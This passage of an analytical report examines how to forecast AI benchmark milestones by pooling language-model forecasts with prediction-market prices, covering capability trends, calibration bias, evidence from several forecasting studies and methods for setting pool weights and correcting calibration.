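Combining many benchmarks gives a steadier trend. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research organization Epoch AI. They fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to the formula

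score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A model scores 50% when C equals D. The curve flattens near the top, so a small gain in capability adds only about two thirds as many points at 80% as at 50%. This is the slowdown that a straight line through HLE scores misses.

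The leading models' capability rose fairly steadily, by about 0.55 units a year. An analyst can extend that trend, then use the formula to convert the result into a score on a chosen benchmark. The conversion is least reliable for new and difficult benchmarks, because few models have scored well enough on them to estimate D precisely.

The method's known error came with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Ho and colleagues extended the trend as it stood at the start of September 2024, just before the first of these models came out, and found that it would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. They chose that date as close to the worst case, so a small error is a fairly good result. Forecasts for single benchmarks can be much less accurate. On FrontierMath, the best score rose from 2% to 25% within months of the benchmark's release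 in November 2024, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025).

Detecting a change in the trend as it happens is harder. Ho and colleagues found in retrospect that the pace nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. But their detector raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average when run on simulated data with no acceleration. A language model might do better because it can read about a new training method before the scores arrive, although none of these studies tested that. It seems sensible to include the extrapolation in the prompt and ask the model for reasons to depart from it.

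### Where milestone forecasts go wrong

Outdated knowledge is the easiest failure to reduce, because the prompt can state the current record, as Wu and colleagues' prompt did for HLE. More background from before the training cutoff is a weak substitute. When GPT-5.4 could search only that older material, its score for estimating when later events happened rose from 0.24 to 0.31. With unrestricted search, which could turn up the answer, it scored 0.75.

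However, search can make a model worse at reading the question. In an example from Wu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 found a paper on metal catalysts and answered Yes, although the question applied only to particles smaller than 2 nanometers and the paper's summary made no claim about that size. On altered questions about events after its training cutoff, unrestricted search worsened GPT-5.4's Brier score from 0.296 to 0.518, while on the unaltered versions it improved the score from 0.242 to 0.016. The model apparently found the right paper but overlooked the changed detail. On the HLE question, the equivalent mistake would be to find a headline about a score of 82% and miss that it was on HLE-Diamond. It's worth having the model list every condition in the rules and check each one before it gives a probability.

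Language models also tend to hedge towards 50%. Bridgewater's researchers found that models often give about 60% when the evidence supports 85%, and that they stop at 95% even when the outcome is certain, because "unexpected things might happen". The researchers' system corrects this with Platt scaling, which pushes forecasts away from 50%. In milestone forecasts, hedging would overstate the chances of unlikely milestones and understate those of near-certain ones.

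But all six models in CUSP were overconfident on the yes-or-no questions, with calibration errors between 0.16 and 0.31. The two findings are compatible, because how bold a model's forecasts should be depends on how well it can tell likely events from unlikely ones. A model that is right half the time should forecast 50%. No one has measured how well models can do this for AI milestones, so a correction borrowed from ForecastBench could make those forecasts worse.

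### Do models expect progress too late?

In CUSP, all six models predicted dates that were too late, by a median of 4 months for LLaMA 3.3, 6.5 for GPT-5.4 and 26 for GPT-4o. Forecasts were also too late for OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a computer. In April 2026, when the record was 79.6%, the models had to predict when it would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% in May, earlier than any of them had predicted.

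The CUSP medians exaggerate the bias, because every advance in the collection had happened by March 2026. Suppose a forecaster expects four advances in December 2026, but two arrive in January 2026 and two in late 2027. Two of the forecasts were too late and two were too early, but a collection that closes in March 2026 includes only the first two advances, so the forecaster looks consistently late. Even an unbiased forecaster would look somewhat late on such a test, and we can't tell from Wu and colleagues' figures how much of the bias is real. OSWorld avoids this problem because the researchers chose the question before anyone knew the answer, but it is only one question.

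The HLE forecasts lean the same way at longer range, and there are reasons to expect a real bias. Human forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress, and models learn from what humans write. A prompt that favors the status quo adds to the effect. I think this evidence suggests that models place milestones somewhat too late, but no study has measured this bias in probabilities for AI milestones, so there is no sound basis for adding a fixed number of points to a model's forecast. If traders have the same bias, the two forecasts will agree and both be too low, and no choice of weight can fix that.

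## Whether models add information that prices lack

Combining a model's forecast with a market price improves on the price only if the forecast contains information that the price lacks. Researchers have looked for such information in thousands of market questions, and their results conflict. None of them combined prices and model forecasts on AI milestones, so any conclusion about milestones is an inference from other kinds of questions.

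### A pool that beat liquid markets

The strongest evidence that models add information that prices lack comes from Bridgewater's *AIA Forecaster*. The paper uses 322 markets on politics, economics, finance, AI and other technology, all of which resolved between April 2 and May 23, 2025. It excludes markets that had been open for less than a week or had traded fewer than 5,000 contracts. Bridgewater's system forecast each market on five dates, which gave 1,610 questions, and a regression then found the best weights for a linear pool. The paper repeats the analysis on 76 market questions from ForecastBench.

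| Questions | Market | Model | Pool | Model weight (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid markets | 0.111 | 0.126 | 0.106 | 0.33 (0.12 to 0.47) |
| ForecastBench markets | 0.097 | 0.075 | 0.079 | 0.87 (0.42 to 1.00) |

On the liquid markets, the pool's gain over the price was about 4%, compared with 0.7% in the earnings-call experiment.

These numbers fit the best-weight formula. The model's excess score E was 0.0152, so a best weight of 0.33 implies a disagreement D of about 0.045, or a typical gap of 21 percentage points between forecast and price. Combining the two should then improve on the market's score of 0.1106 by 0.33² × 0.045 = 0.0049, giving 0.1057. The researchers got 0.106 when they scored each question with weights fitted on the others.

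The size of the gain is much less certain. With D held fixed, the ends of the interval for the weight correspond to gains of 0.0006 and 0.0099. The uncertainty may be greater, because the five forecasts for each market share one outcome, and the paper doesn't say whether the interval accounts for this. The paper's two intervals also don't match. If the model's weight could be as low as 0.12, the market's could be as high as 0.88, but the paper gives an upper limit of 0.80.

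On the ForecastBench questions, the model alone did best. By the formula, a pool with the ideal weight would have scored just under 0.075. The actual pool scored 0.079 because each weight was estimated from only 75 other questions, which was too few.

Part of the gain on liquid markets could come from correcting the price rather than from new information in the model's forecasts. If prices were too extreme, mixing in a 50% forecast for every question would also have helped, but the study didn't include that comparison.

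The choice of markets could also have favored the model. A contract with a December deadline could enter a sample of markets that resolved in April and May only if it resolved early, which usually means the event happened. Such a sample contains too many Yes outcomes and favors any forecaster who leans toward Yes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, three older models without search overestimated the chance of Yes by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Bridgewater's system may not have the same bias, but the problem matters for AI milestones, which often have distant deadlines and resolve early when the answer is Yes.

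Leakage seems a smaller worry for this system, though the same markets show how much it can distort results. OpenAI's open-weight model OSS-120b scored 0.1076 on them, better than the price. The researchers found that 17% of its news searches had returned information from after the forecast date, which affected 57% of the questions. They estimated that 1.65% of their own system's search results leaked such information. On the 64 live markets from August 2025, where nothing could leak, their system's score of 0.1002 was better than the price's 0.1111, but 64 markets are too few to show that the system is more accurate.

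The paper has no results by topic, so pooling may have helped more with the AI contracts in the sample than with the others, or not at all.

### Hundreds of forecasters that lost to the price

ForecastBench's own records suggest that models don't add information that prices lack. Dominus (2026) reanalyzed 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions in *The Copier Line*. Of the 527 forecasters with at least 50 such questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market price. None did significantly better after a standard correction for multiple tests. Dominus is a pseudonym, so readers can't check for conflicts of interest, but the data and code are public.

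Two forecasters came close to significance after the correction. Cassi AI's system beat the price by 0.0220 and the median superforecaster beat it by 0.0173, and either result would be significant if tested alone. Dominus argues that these two don't need the correction, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This argument is weak for Cassi, because the Forecasting Research Institute singled it out for its high score on the same benchmark, so the choice wasn't independent of the data.

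Dominus's test uses the market price on the day forecasts were due, which is ten days newer than the price in the prompt. The post's statement that the 442 lost to "the price they were handed" is therefore not quite accurate. On 3,175 questions with both prices, the newer one scored 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843, so a forecaster could copy the price in the prompt, or improve on it slightly, and still be among the 442. Dominus also compared the published leaderboard with the older price, and 204 of 273 entries scored no better than a copy of it would have.

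Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, also describes ForecastBench's scoring rule as using the market's squared error to measure how difficult a question was. Murphy notes that the "market price" for Metaculus questions is the community forecast. The 442 therefore lost to a mixture of prices and crowd forecasts.

A forecast that scores worse than the price can still be useful in a pool, as long as its excess score is smaller than D. Bridgewater's system scored 0.015 worse than the price on the liquid markets and still received a third of the weight.

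Dominus doesn't report D, but it must be small for some entries. One anonymous entry, "red-lizard", was within half a percentage point of the market price on 67% of its forecasts.

### Measuring what a forecast adds

Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, tried to measure directly how much information models add to market prices. The paper names no individual authors. Vaticinus discloses in a footnote that it develops forecasting systems, so it may benefit if readers conclude that off-the-shelf models add nothing.

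Their method fits two logistic regressions to the same outcomes. One uses only the log-odds of the market price, and the other adds the log-odds of the model forecast. The added information is the improvement in fit per question:

ΔLL = (1/N) × [LL(price and forecast) − LL(price only)].

LL is the log-likelihood, the sum of the natural logarithms of the probabilities that a regression gave to the actual outcomes. Its unit is the nat. An improvement of 0.001 nats is like raising the probability of the actual outcome from 50% to 50.05%, and an improvement of 0.09 nats is like raising it from 50% to 54.7%.

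An advantage of this measure over Bridgewater's pool is that it doesn't credit the model for correcting a miscalibrated price, since the price-only regression can already do that.

Any extra variable improves the fit a little, even a column of random numbers. The average improvement from a useless variable is 1/(2N), which is 0.002 nats for 250 questions and 0.018 for 28. The researchers subtract this amount from the measured improvement.

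After the correction, 342 combinations of model and prompt added an average of 0.0012 nats over 25 ForecastBench rounds from July 2024 to May 2026. About three quarters of the uncorrected figure was bias. In the only round with data on human forecasters, 23 superforecasters added an average of 0.091 nats.

The estimate for superforecasters is much less certain than the one for models. On the 56 questions both groups answered, superforecasters added 0.084 nats and models added −0.003. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.004 to 0.177, so the superforecasters' advantage could be negligible or twice the estimate.

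These results can be roughly compared with Bridgewater's because, if a combined forecast is calibrated, its gain in nats is at least twice its gain in Brier score. The models' average gain of 0.0012 nats on ForecastBench therefore corresponds to at most 0.0006 in Brier score. Bridgewater's Brier gain of 0.0049 would correspond to at least 0.0098 nats, about eight times the ForecastBench average. The two studies conflict, even if some of Bridgewater's gain came from correcting the price.

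Vaticinus Research also explains why ordinary leaderboards are poor guides for choosing forecasters to pool with the price. Subtracting the price's score from every forecaster's score on the same questions leaves the ranking unchanged, so a ranking by "edge over the market" is identical to the Brier ranking. In the July 2024 round, the price beat all 130 combinations of model and prompt. The best combination, GPT-4o with the price in its prompt, added −0.0005 nats. Fourteen of the top 15 combinations had the price in the prompt.

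ΔLL also can't be used to choose between Claude and GPT as the model to combine with market prices. When it was calculated separately on two random halves of the questions, the two rankings of models had a correlation of only 0.09. The measure does work for large groups of forecasts.

### Why the results differ

Search is the most convincing explanation. Bridgewater's researchers tested their system on the ForecastBench markets with and without search, and with and without the price. The price alone scored 0.096.

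| | Price hidden | Price in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Search | 0.085 | 0.075 |

Without search, the model did worse than the market price even when the price was in the prompt, as did most entries in Dominus's analysis. The model beat the price when it could search, even without the price in the prompt.

ForecastBench's standard runs use simple prompts, some with news articles attached, so their models can't follow up on what they find. OpenAI's o3, the model inside Bridgewater's system, also took part in the standard runs, where it added −0.001 nats. That figure is noisy, but it suggests that the research process matters more than the model.

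Blind forecasts from *TimeSeek* fit the same explanation. *TimeSeek* tested ten models on 150 Kalshi markets at five points in each market's life. Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score was 59% worse than the market's without search and 7% worse with search.

The evidence from other search systems on ForecastBench is weaker. The research-and-tool systems that outside teams entered added 0.0040 nats on average, but almost all of that disappears when their best round is excluded. Some of these systems also searched the live web, which makes leakage more likely.

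Newer models don't explain the conflict. In the standard runs, models released by mid-2024 added 0.0014 nats, and those released in 2026 added −0.0024 nats. General forecasting skill improved over that period, but this seems to have brought the models' forecasts closer to the price without adding much information that the price lacked.

The age of the market price can affect how much forecasters appear to add to it. Vaticinus Research gives the market a score of 0.131 on 56 questions from July 2024, while Dominus gives it 0.100 on 57 questions from the same round. The most likely reason is that Vaticinus Research used the older price from the prompt and Dominus used the price from the due date. The superforecasters' lead over the market is 0.044 in the first analysis and 0.017 in the second. More than half of their lead in the first analysis may therefore have come from ten days of news that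 the older price didn't reflect.

The same problem affects Murphy's results, which are among the best for any forecasting system. Murphy's BLF, built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, keeps a probability and a written summary of the evidence, and revises both after each search. Murphy tested it on 200 ForecastBench market questions from October and November 2025. The scores below are converted from the paper's Brier Index.

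| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| BLF, price hidden | 0.052 |
| Market price alone | 0.034 |
| BLF with the price, after recalibration | 0.022 |

BLF was the only system in the comparison to beat the price significantly. Cassi, GPT-5, Grok 4.20 and Foresight-32B all had the price too, and none did. (This was an earlier version of Cassi's system than the one in Dominus's analysis.)

A gain of 0.012 over a price that was already so accurate is remarkable. If Murphy used the price from the prompt, BLF could search ten days of news that the price did not reflect. Across Dominus's 3,175 questions, those ten days accounted for a gain of 0.0076.

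A handful of leaked answers could also account for the gain. A price of 10% on an event that happens has a squared error of 0.81, so three leaks on questions like that would be enough. Murphy's audit puts undetected leakage at 1.5%, which would be three of 200 questions, though the audit may have counted search results instead of questions.

Showing a model the market price affects its score far more than it affects how much information the model adds to the price. Vaticinus Research compared 46 matched pairs of standard runs, with and without the price. Seeing the price typically moved forecasts 8 percentage points closer to it and improved the Brier score by 0.033. The added information stayed close to zero, at 0.0008 nats without the price and 0.0028 with it.

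Bridgewater's forecasts for the liquid markets were probably made without the market price. The paper doesn't state this for the pooling test, but the forecasts typically differed from the price by 21 points, which is a wide gap for a model that was given the price. The revised earnings-call forecasts, which started from the price, differed from it by about 12 points. A model can also find the price by searching for the market's own page, so Bridgewater blocked the largest prediction-market sites in the experiments that hid the price.

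Trading volume alone doesn't explain the conflicting results. A model should have more to add in thinly traded markets, yet Bridgewater found that a model added information in busy ones, and the ForecastBench questions include play-money prices from Manifold. The mix of questions may matter more. Half of ForecastBench's market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, where even an excellent forecaster can rarely improve the Brier score by much.

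### Where models do best against prices

Models perform best relative to the market when the market is unsure. The table below shows results from *TimeSeek* for Claude Opus 4.5 with search. The last column covers cases in which Claude's forecast and the market price differed by more than 20 percentage points.

| Market price | Claude's Brier score | Claude closer to the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 40% to 60% | 30% better | 81% of 68 cases |
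| 30% to 40%, or 60% to 70% | 7% better | 65% of 52 cases |
| 10% to 30%, or 70% to 90% | 19% worse | Not reported |
| Below 10%, or above 90% | 69% worse | 20% of 81 cases |

Dominus found the same pattern across ForecastBench, where the average forecaster did best relative to the market when prices were near 50%. The earnings-call contracts also fit this pattern, since the model did best on them at prices between 50% and 70%.

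How the models compared with the price also depended on timing. Just after a market opened, four of the ten models beat the price, and Claude's score was 17% better than the price's. Just before the close, all ten did much worse than the price, and Claude's score was 83% worse. Early prices often rest on a few trades, while late prices include news that a model may miss in a single round of searching.

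These findings conflict on the HLE question. The invented price of 40% is in the range where Claude did best. But Kalshi's contract was already trading in May and runs until December 31, so by early December about 90% or more of its life has passed. *TimeSeek* has no results for this combination of an uncertain price and a market late in its life.

On the 30 science and technology markets, the category closest to AI, all ten models did worse than the price. Claude came closest, at 15% worse. Search made six of the ten models worse in this category, although it helped every model on sports and economics. The sample is small, and the paper reports neither confidence intervals nor how many of the markets were about AI. Still, search is the best explanation for Bridgewater's success, so its poor record here is a reason to doubt that the success would carry over to AI milestones.

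### Do models and markets make the same mistakes?

In *TimeSeek*, the correlation between the size of a model's error and the size of the market's error ranged from 0.19 for Intellect-3 to 0.41 for Grok 4.1. None of the two-model averages the paper tested beat the market. The paper didn't average a model's forecast with the market price, but its figures show that doing so would have helped.

Giving the model a small weight improves on the price if the average product of the model's and the market's errors is smaller than the market's Brier score, which is equivalent to E being less than D. Claude's overall score was 6.8% worse than the market's, and the correlation between the sizes of their errors was 0.21. Given these figures, the condition must hold if the standard deviation of the market's error sizes is more than about 27% of their mean. For roughly calibrated prices with *TimeSeek*'s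 mix of certain and uncertain markets, that ratio would be around 85%. Some positive weight on Claude would therefore have beaten the price across the whole sample, but nobody could have known the right weight in advance, and the result may not hold for science and technology markets alone.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports a much higher correlation, 0.77, between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 Metaculus questions, and concludes that the three models work almost as a single source. That figure overstates their similarity because it is based on signed errors (the forecast minus the outcome). These tend to be negative for every forecaster when the answer is Yes and positive when it is No. If two forecasters guessed independently at random around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and half the questions resolved Yes, their signed errors would have a correlation of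 0.86. The 0.77 is therefore not comparable with *TimeSeek*'s figures, and it doesn't show that adding another company's model is pointless.

A model whose mistakes differ from the market's can still be too inaccurate to add information. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models without search about 208 questions from Manifold. Their average forecast scored 0.266, worse than answering 50% every time. Manifold's price at the start of August 2025, the latest training cutoff among the models, scored 0.132. The average forecast would deserve weight alongside the price only if the two differed by more than 37 percentage points on a typical question.

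Douven also trained a regression to combine the 15 models and tested it on 94 questions that resolved after all the models' training cutoffs. The regression scored 0.241, compared with 0.313 for the plain average. Its weights depended more on how unusual a model's errors were than on the model's accuracy, and nine of the fifteen were negative. Douven takes this as evidence that the benefit comes from the models making different errors. But 0.241 is barely better than the 0.25 for a constant 50% forecast, and much of the improvement could have come from making overconfident forecasts more cautious.

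Combining people with models can also fail when one side is much stronger. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, had models and people rank 30 Kickstarter projects by how much money they would raise, while fundraising was still open. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the final one, while the human evaluators' correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.45. Neither crowd averages nor human–AI teams beat the best single model, which is a hard standard because nobody knew beforehand which model would be best. The people also weren't trading, so the result is weak evidence about combining model forecasts with market prices.

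### Traders who use language models

Traders can use the same language models as everyone else. If they trade on the models' answers, the price already reflects part of the model forecast, so combining the two improves the forecast less.

Suppose traders have moved the price a fraction c of the way toward the model forecast, and that w* would have been the best model weight before they did. The best weight on the new price is

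(w* − c) / (1 − c),

and the remaining gain is (w* − c)²D, where D is the original disagreement. With Bridgewater's figures of w* = 0.33 and D = 0.045, a move of only 20% cuts the best weight to 0.16 and the gain from 0.0049 to 0.0008. If traders move the price more than 33% of the way, they have relied on the model too much, and the best weight is negative. None of this makes the best possible pool any less accurate. The price has simply done more of the work.

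There is little evidence that traders or other forecasters are moving toward language models' forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* tracks 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022. After adjusting for the crowd's general movement toward the truth, it found no detectable shift toward the models' forecasts. But the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. The post-launch forecasts also date from around February 2023, when few forecasters could have been relying on ChatGPT. Metaculus forecasters don't trade, so the result doesn't establish what traders do in 2026.

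In the more recent ForecastBench trend, the information that standard runs add beyond the price fell by about 0.004 nats a year between 2024 and 2026. This would be expected if traders were using the models, but the models may also have moved closer to public opinion on their own. Vaticinus Research cite a 2026 study by Jeddi and colleagues in which more accurate models had errors more like the human crowd's and so added less to a combined forecast.

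People who trade AI contracts probably use language models more than most traders do, though no study has measured this. Those trading the HLE question can easily ask a chatbot for a probability first. The price is less likely to reflect the findings of a slower search through release notes, rival leaderboards and the contract's exact rules.

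## Setting the weight and correcting calibration

Nobody has published a weight for the language model's forecast that was estimated on AI milestones. An analyst can fit the weight to resolved questions, use one estimated on other markets, or combine the two.

### Fitting the weight

The fitted weight is the slope from regressing the outcome's distance from the price (o − m) on the model forecast's distance from it (l − m):

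ŵ = Σ(l − m)(o − m) / Σ(l − m)².

The regression has no intercept because the linear pool has no term that shifts every forecast by the same amount. Here is the calculation for the four invented questions in set B, where the market and the model made different mistakes.

| Outcome | Market | Model | l − m | o − m | Product | (l − m)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.90 | 0.30 | −0.60 | 0.10 | −0.06 | 0.36 |
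| No | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.30 | −0.06 | 0.04 |
| Yes | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| No | 0.70 | 0.10 | −0.60 | −0.70 | 0.42 | 0.36 |

The products add up to 0.40 and the squares to 0.80, so the weight is 0.50. Two questions account for 90% of the sum of squares, so the largest disagreements mostly determine the weight. If the last question had resolved Yes, the weight would have been −0.25, and the analyst would have used 0.

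After the fit, the error that remains on each question is o − p, the pool's own error. The weight's standard error is therefore approximately

√(B_pool / (N × D)),

where N is the number of independent questions. For the four questions above, it is 0.45.

Bridgewater's liquid markets had a pool score of 0.106 and a D of about 0.045. With 322 independent questions, the standard error of the fitted weight is 0.085, and the 95% margin is ±0.17. With 60 questions, which would be a good collection of resolved AI milestones, the margin is ±0.39. A fitted weight of 0.33 would then be compatible with a true weight anywhere from 0 to 0.72.

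*AIA Forecaster* probably accounted for the fact that the five forecasts on each market share one outcome. Its interval for the model weight runs from 0.12 to 0.47, a margin of about ±0.17. According to the formula, treating all 1,610 forecasts as independent should have given a margin nearer ±0.08.

The same calculation for the earnings-call contracts gives 0.27 ± 0.21, and the true uncertainty is probably larger because the calculation treats 856 contracts from only 70 calls as independent. Kim and colleagues' data therefore can't distinguish a model weight of 0.3 from one of 0.1.

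Many AI milestones are not independent, as with Kalshi's nine HLE contracts. A bootstrap accounts for this if the analyst resamples whole groups of milestones, by benchmark or model release, with replacement. The analyst refits the weight on each resample and checks how much it varies. The formula will also be too optimistic if the pool makes its biggest errors where the two sources disagree most.

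### Why a fixed weight often wins

Economists have known for decades that simple averages of forecasts tend to beat averages with estimated weights. They call this the forecast combination puzzle, and *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) traces the term to Stock and Watson in 2004. Smith and Wallis's explanation, summarized in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017), is that estimating the weights adds error, which can be larger than the error that better weights remove.

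For a market and a model, the cost is easy to calculate. A weight of w instead of the best weight w* worsens the Brier score by

(w − w*)² × D.

For a fitted weight, the average of (w − w*)² is the squared standard error, so the expected loss from fitting is B_pool / N. With 60 questions, that is 0.106 / 60 = 0.0018. Using a fixed weight of 0.5 when the best weight was 0.33 would have lost only 0.0013. A fixed weight does better on average than a fitted one if it is within one standard error of the best weight. With 60 questions, the standard error is 0.20.

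The formula also shows why it is hard to prove one weight better than another. At a D of 0.045, missing the best weight by 0.1 worsens the score by only 0.00045. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) makes this argument more generally: when two combinations use the same forecasts with different weights, random variation in the forecasts is much larger than the effect of the weights, so standard tests can't distinguish the combinations.

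*On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* cites work by Hendry and Clements in which fitted weights can do worse than equal ones after a break in the data. In AI forecasting, such a break occurs whenever a better forecasting model appears. For example, a weight fitted to GPT-5's forecasts in 2025 reflects the accuracy of a model that few analysts would use now.

A fixed weight can differ from 0.5. Krüger (2024), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, proves that equal weights are optimal if all the forecasts have the same expected score and every pair disagrees by the same amount. Two forecasts form only one pair, so the second condition always holds, and equal weights are optimal if the model is as accurate as the market. Krüger considers equal accuracy a plausible default when the track record is short. It is less plausible for a market and a language model,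 since most of the evidence from other questions favors the market.

### Combining a starting weight with the data

A compromise is to begin with a weight borrowed from other markets and let the AI questions move it. Each estimate counts in proportion to 1 divided by its squared standard error. Suppose the starting weight is 0.3 with a standard error of 0.1, and 60 resolved AI questions give a fitted weight of 0.6 with a standard error of 0.198. The two estimates then count for 100 and 25.5, and the combined weight is

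(100 × 0.3 + 25.5 × 0.6) / 125.5 = 0.36.

The starting weight dominates, perhaps more than it should. Its standard error of 0.1 is as precise as a fit to about 236 independent AI questions, and nobody has that many. The evidence from other markets also varies more than that standard error suggests. The best weight was 0.27 for GPT-5.1's revised earnings-call forecasts and roughly 0.12 for its blind ones. Bridgewater's system got a weight of 0.33 on liquid markets and 0.87 on ForecastBench markets, while the standard ForecastBench runs added almost nothing to the price.

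A starting weight of 0.3 is defensible for a blind forecast from a system that searches well. For a single prompt without search, a weight near 0 would be better. In either case, a standard error of 0.2 seems more realistic than 0.1, and using it raises the combined weight in the example from 0.36 to 0.45.

A starting weight of 0.2 may be better than 0.3 for someone who mainly wants to avoid doing worse than the market price. A pool beats the market if the model's weight is less than twice the best weight, so a weight of 0.3 beats the market only if the best weight is above 0.15, while a weight of 0.2 does so if the best weight is above 0.10.

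### When the weight should change

A single weight applies equally to a busy market the day before a deadline and a thinly traded one a year ahead. Krüger shows that weights that respond to more information can't do worse on average, if they use it optimally. But sixty questions are too few to find the optimal weights. With two groups of 30, each group's weight has a standard error of 0.28, so the two weights would have to differ by almost 0.8 for the difference to be statistically significant.

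Evidence for varying the weight therefore has to come from studies of other questions, and some popular reasons for varying it have little support.

| Circumstance | Evidence | Change to the model weight |
|---|---|---|
| Price near 50% | Measured: models did best against such prices in *TimeSeek*, on ForecastBench and, just above 50%, in the earnings-call data | Higher |
| Market close to its end | Measured: all ten models in *TimeSeek* did much worse than the price | Lower |
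| Deadline many months away | Conjecture: market age and time to the deadline are different things, and the tests measured the first | Unknown |
| Few trades | Conjecture: old prices should be easier to beat, but no study here isolated volume | Higher |
| News since the last trade | Partly measured: ten more days of news improved ForecastBench prices from 0.0843 to 0.0767 | Higher if the model has the news |
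| Model saw the price | Estimated: 0.27 for the revised earnings-call forecasts, about 0.12 for the blind ones | Higher, because the forecast already contains the price |

The last row doesn't mean that a price-informed forecast contributes more. News can even justify giving the model forecast a weight of zero, if the price has reacted to an announcement that the model's search missed. In that case, updating the model forecast is better than adjusting the weight.

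A question's subject probably matters more than the model's version. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions, without access to search or market prices. On questions that resolved after the training cutoffs, the Claude versions' Brier scores differed by at most 0.009. Claude Opus 4.6's scores ranged from 0.129 on weather to 0.229 on geopolitics, though part of that range reflects how predictable the outcomes were, and the geopolitics score rests on only 34 questions. On science and technology, the four Claude models scored between 0.159 and 0.190. These scores can't be turned into weights without market prices, but they are a reason to distrust a weight fitted mostly to sports and elections.

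On the HLE question, the uncertain price and the approaching deadline point in opposite directions, so it makes sense to leave the weight alone.

### Why an average of calibrated forecasts is too cautious

Ranjan and Gneiting proved that a weighted average of two or more distinct, calibrated forecasts is never calibrated, even with the right weights. It is underconfident, meaning its probabilities are too close to the middle.

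Suppose two clues determine a developer's chance of reaching a milestone. Each clue is favorable half the time, independently of the other. The chance of success is 90% if both clues are favorable, 50% if one is, and 10% if neither is. The market price reflects only the first clue, and the model's forecast reflects only the second. Each correctly gives a 70% chance when its clue is favorable and 30% when it isn't.

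| Favorable clues | Questions | Market | Model | Equal average | Resolved Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 100 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 90% |
| Market's only | 100 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Model's only | 100 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Neither | 100 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 10% |

When both forecasts are 70%, each rests on a separate piece of favorable evidence, and the two pieces together justify 90%. Their average is still only 70%. Averaging scores 0.19, better than the 0.21 of either forecast alone, but changing the averages of 70% to 90% and those of 30% to 10% would improve the score to 0.17.

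According to Krüger, if the inputs are calibrated, the pool's actual Brier score is better than its own probabilities imply by 2w(1 − w)D. In the example, D is 0.08, so the difference is 0.04, with an actual score of 0.19 and an implied score of 0.23. At a model weight of 0.3, the difference would be 0.019 with the D of the liquid markets and 0.006 with the D of the earnings-call contracts.

Stretching the pool isn't always the right response. If the market price reflected both clues and the model's forecast only one, any positive weight on the model would make the combined forecast worse, so the model should be dropped. The inputs may also already be overconfident. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) show in *Combining Predictive Distributions* that averaging tends to make forecasts more cautious, which they think helps explain why it works so well on overconfident ones. *Forecast combinations* adds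 that when overconfident forecasters mostly agree, their average can still be overconfident. This could easily happen when traders and language models rely on the same leaderboards.

Ranjan and Gneiting's own remedy is the beta-transformed linear pool. It takes the ordinary pool and passes it through the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution:

p′ = H((1 − w)m + wl; α, β).

Setting α = β = 1 leaves the pool unchanged. Equal values above 1 push the pool away from 50%, equal values below 1 pull it toward 50%, and unequal values correct a lean toward Yes or No. In the two-clue example, α = β = 5 turns 0.70 into 0.901 and 0.30 into 0.099, almost exactly the right answers. The method can correct errors in both directions, which the linear pool can't do. But it requires estimating w, α and β together, and 60 questions are barely enough to estimate w alone.

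### Platt scaling and the alternatives

Platt scaling is the more common correction. In its simplest form, it multiplies a forecast's log-odds by a factor a, which is the same as

p′ = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ).

Multiplying a forecast's log-odds by a factor above 1 pushes the forecast toward 0% or 100%, which forecasters call extremizing, and a factor below 1 pulls it toward 50%. The full version also adds a constant to the log-odds to correct a general bias toward Yes or No.

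| Original forecast | a = 0.5 | a = √3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.187 | 0.006 |
| 0.20 | 0.333 | 0.083 |
| 0.46 | 0.480 | 0.431 |
| 0.60 | 0.551 | 0.669 |
| 0.85 | 0.704 | 0.953 |

The factor √3, about 1.73, comes from theoretical work by Neyman and Roughgarden on combining experts whose information overlaps. Bridgewater's researchers used it to avoid fitting a factor to their own test questions. They also tried isotonic regression, which sorts past forecasts and fits a step function that never decreases, and a straight-line fit. Without correction, the average of ten runs scored 0.1140 on ForecastBench questions.

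| Correction | Factor fixed at √3 | Fitted to the same benchmark | Fitted to an older set of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Extremized log-odds average | 0.1085 | – | – |
| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Straight line | – | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

Calibration corrections lost much of their value when they were fitted to questions other than the ones being forecast, and isotonic regression lost the most. It fits a step function that can take almost any non-decreasing shape, so it also fits noise in the sample. An analyst with a few dozen AI milestones should avoid it.

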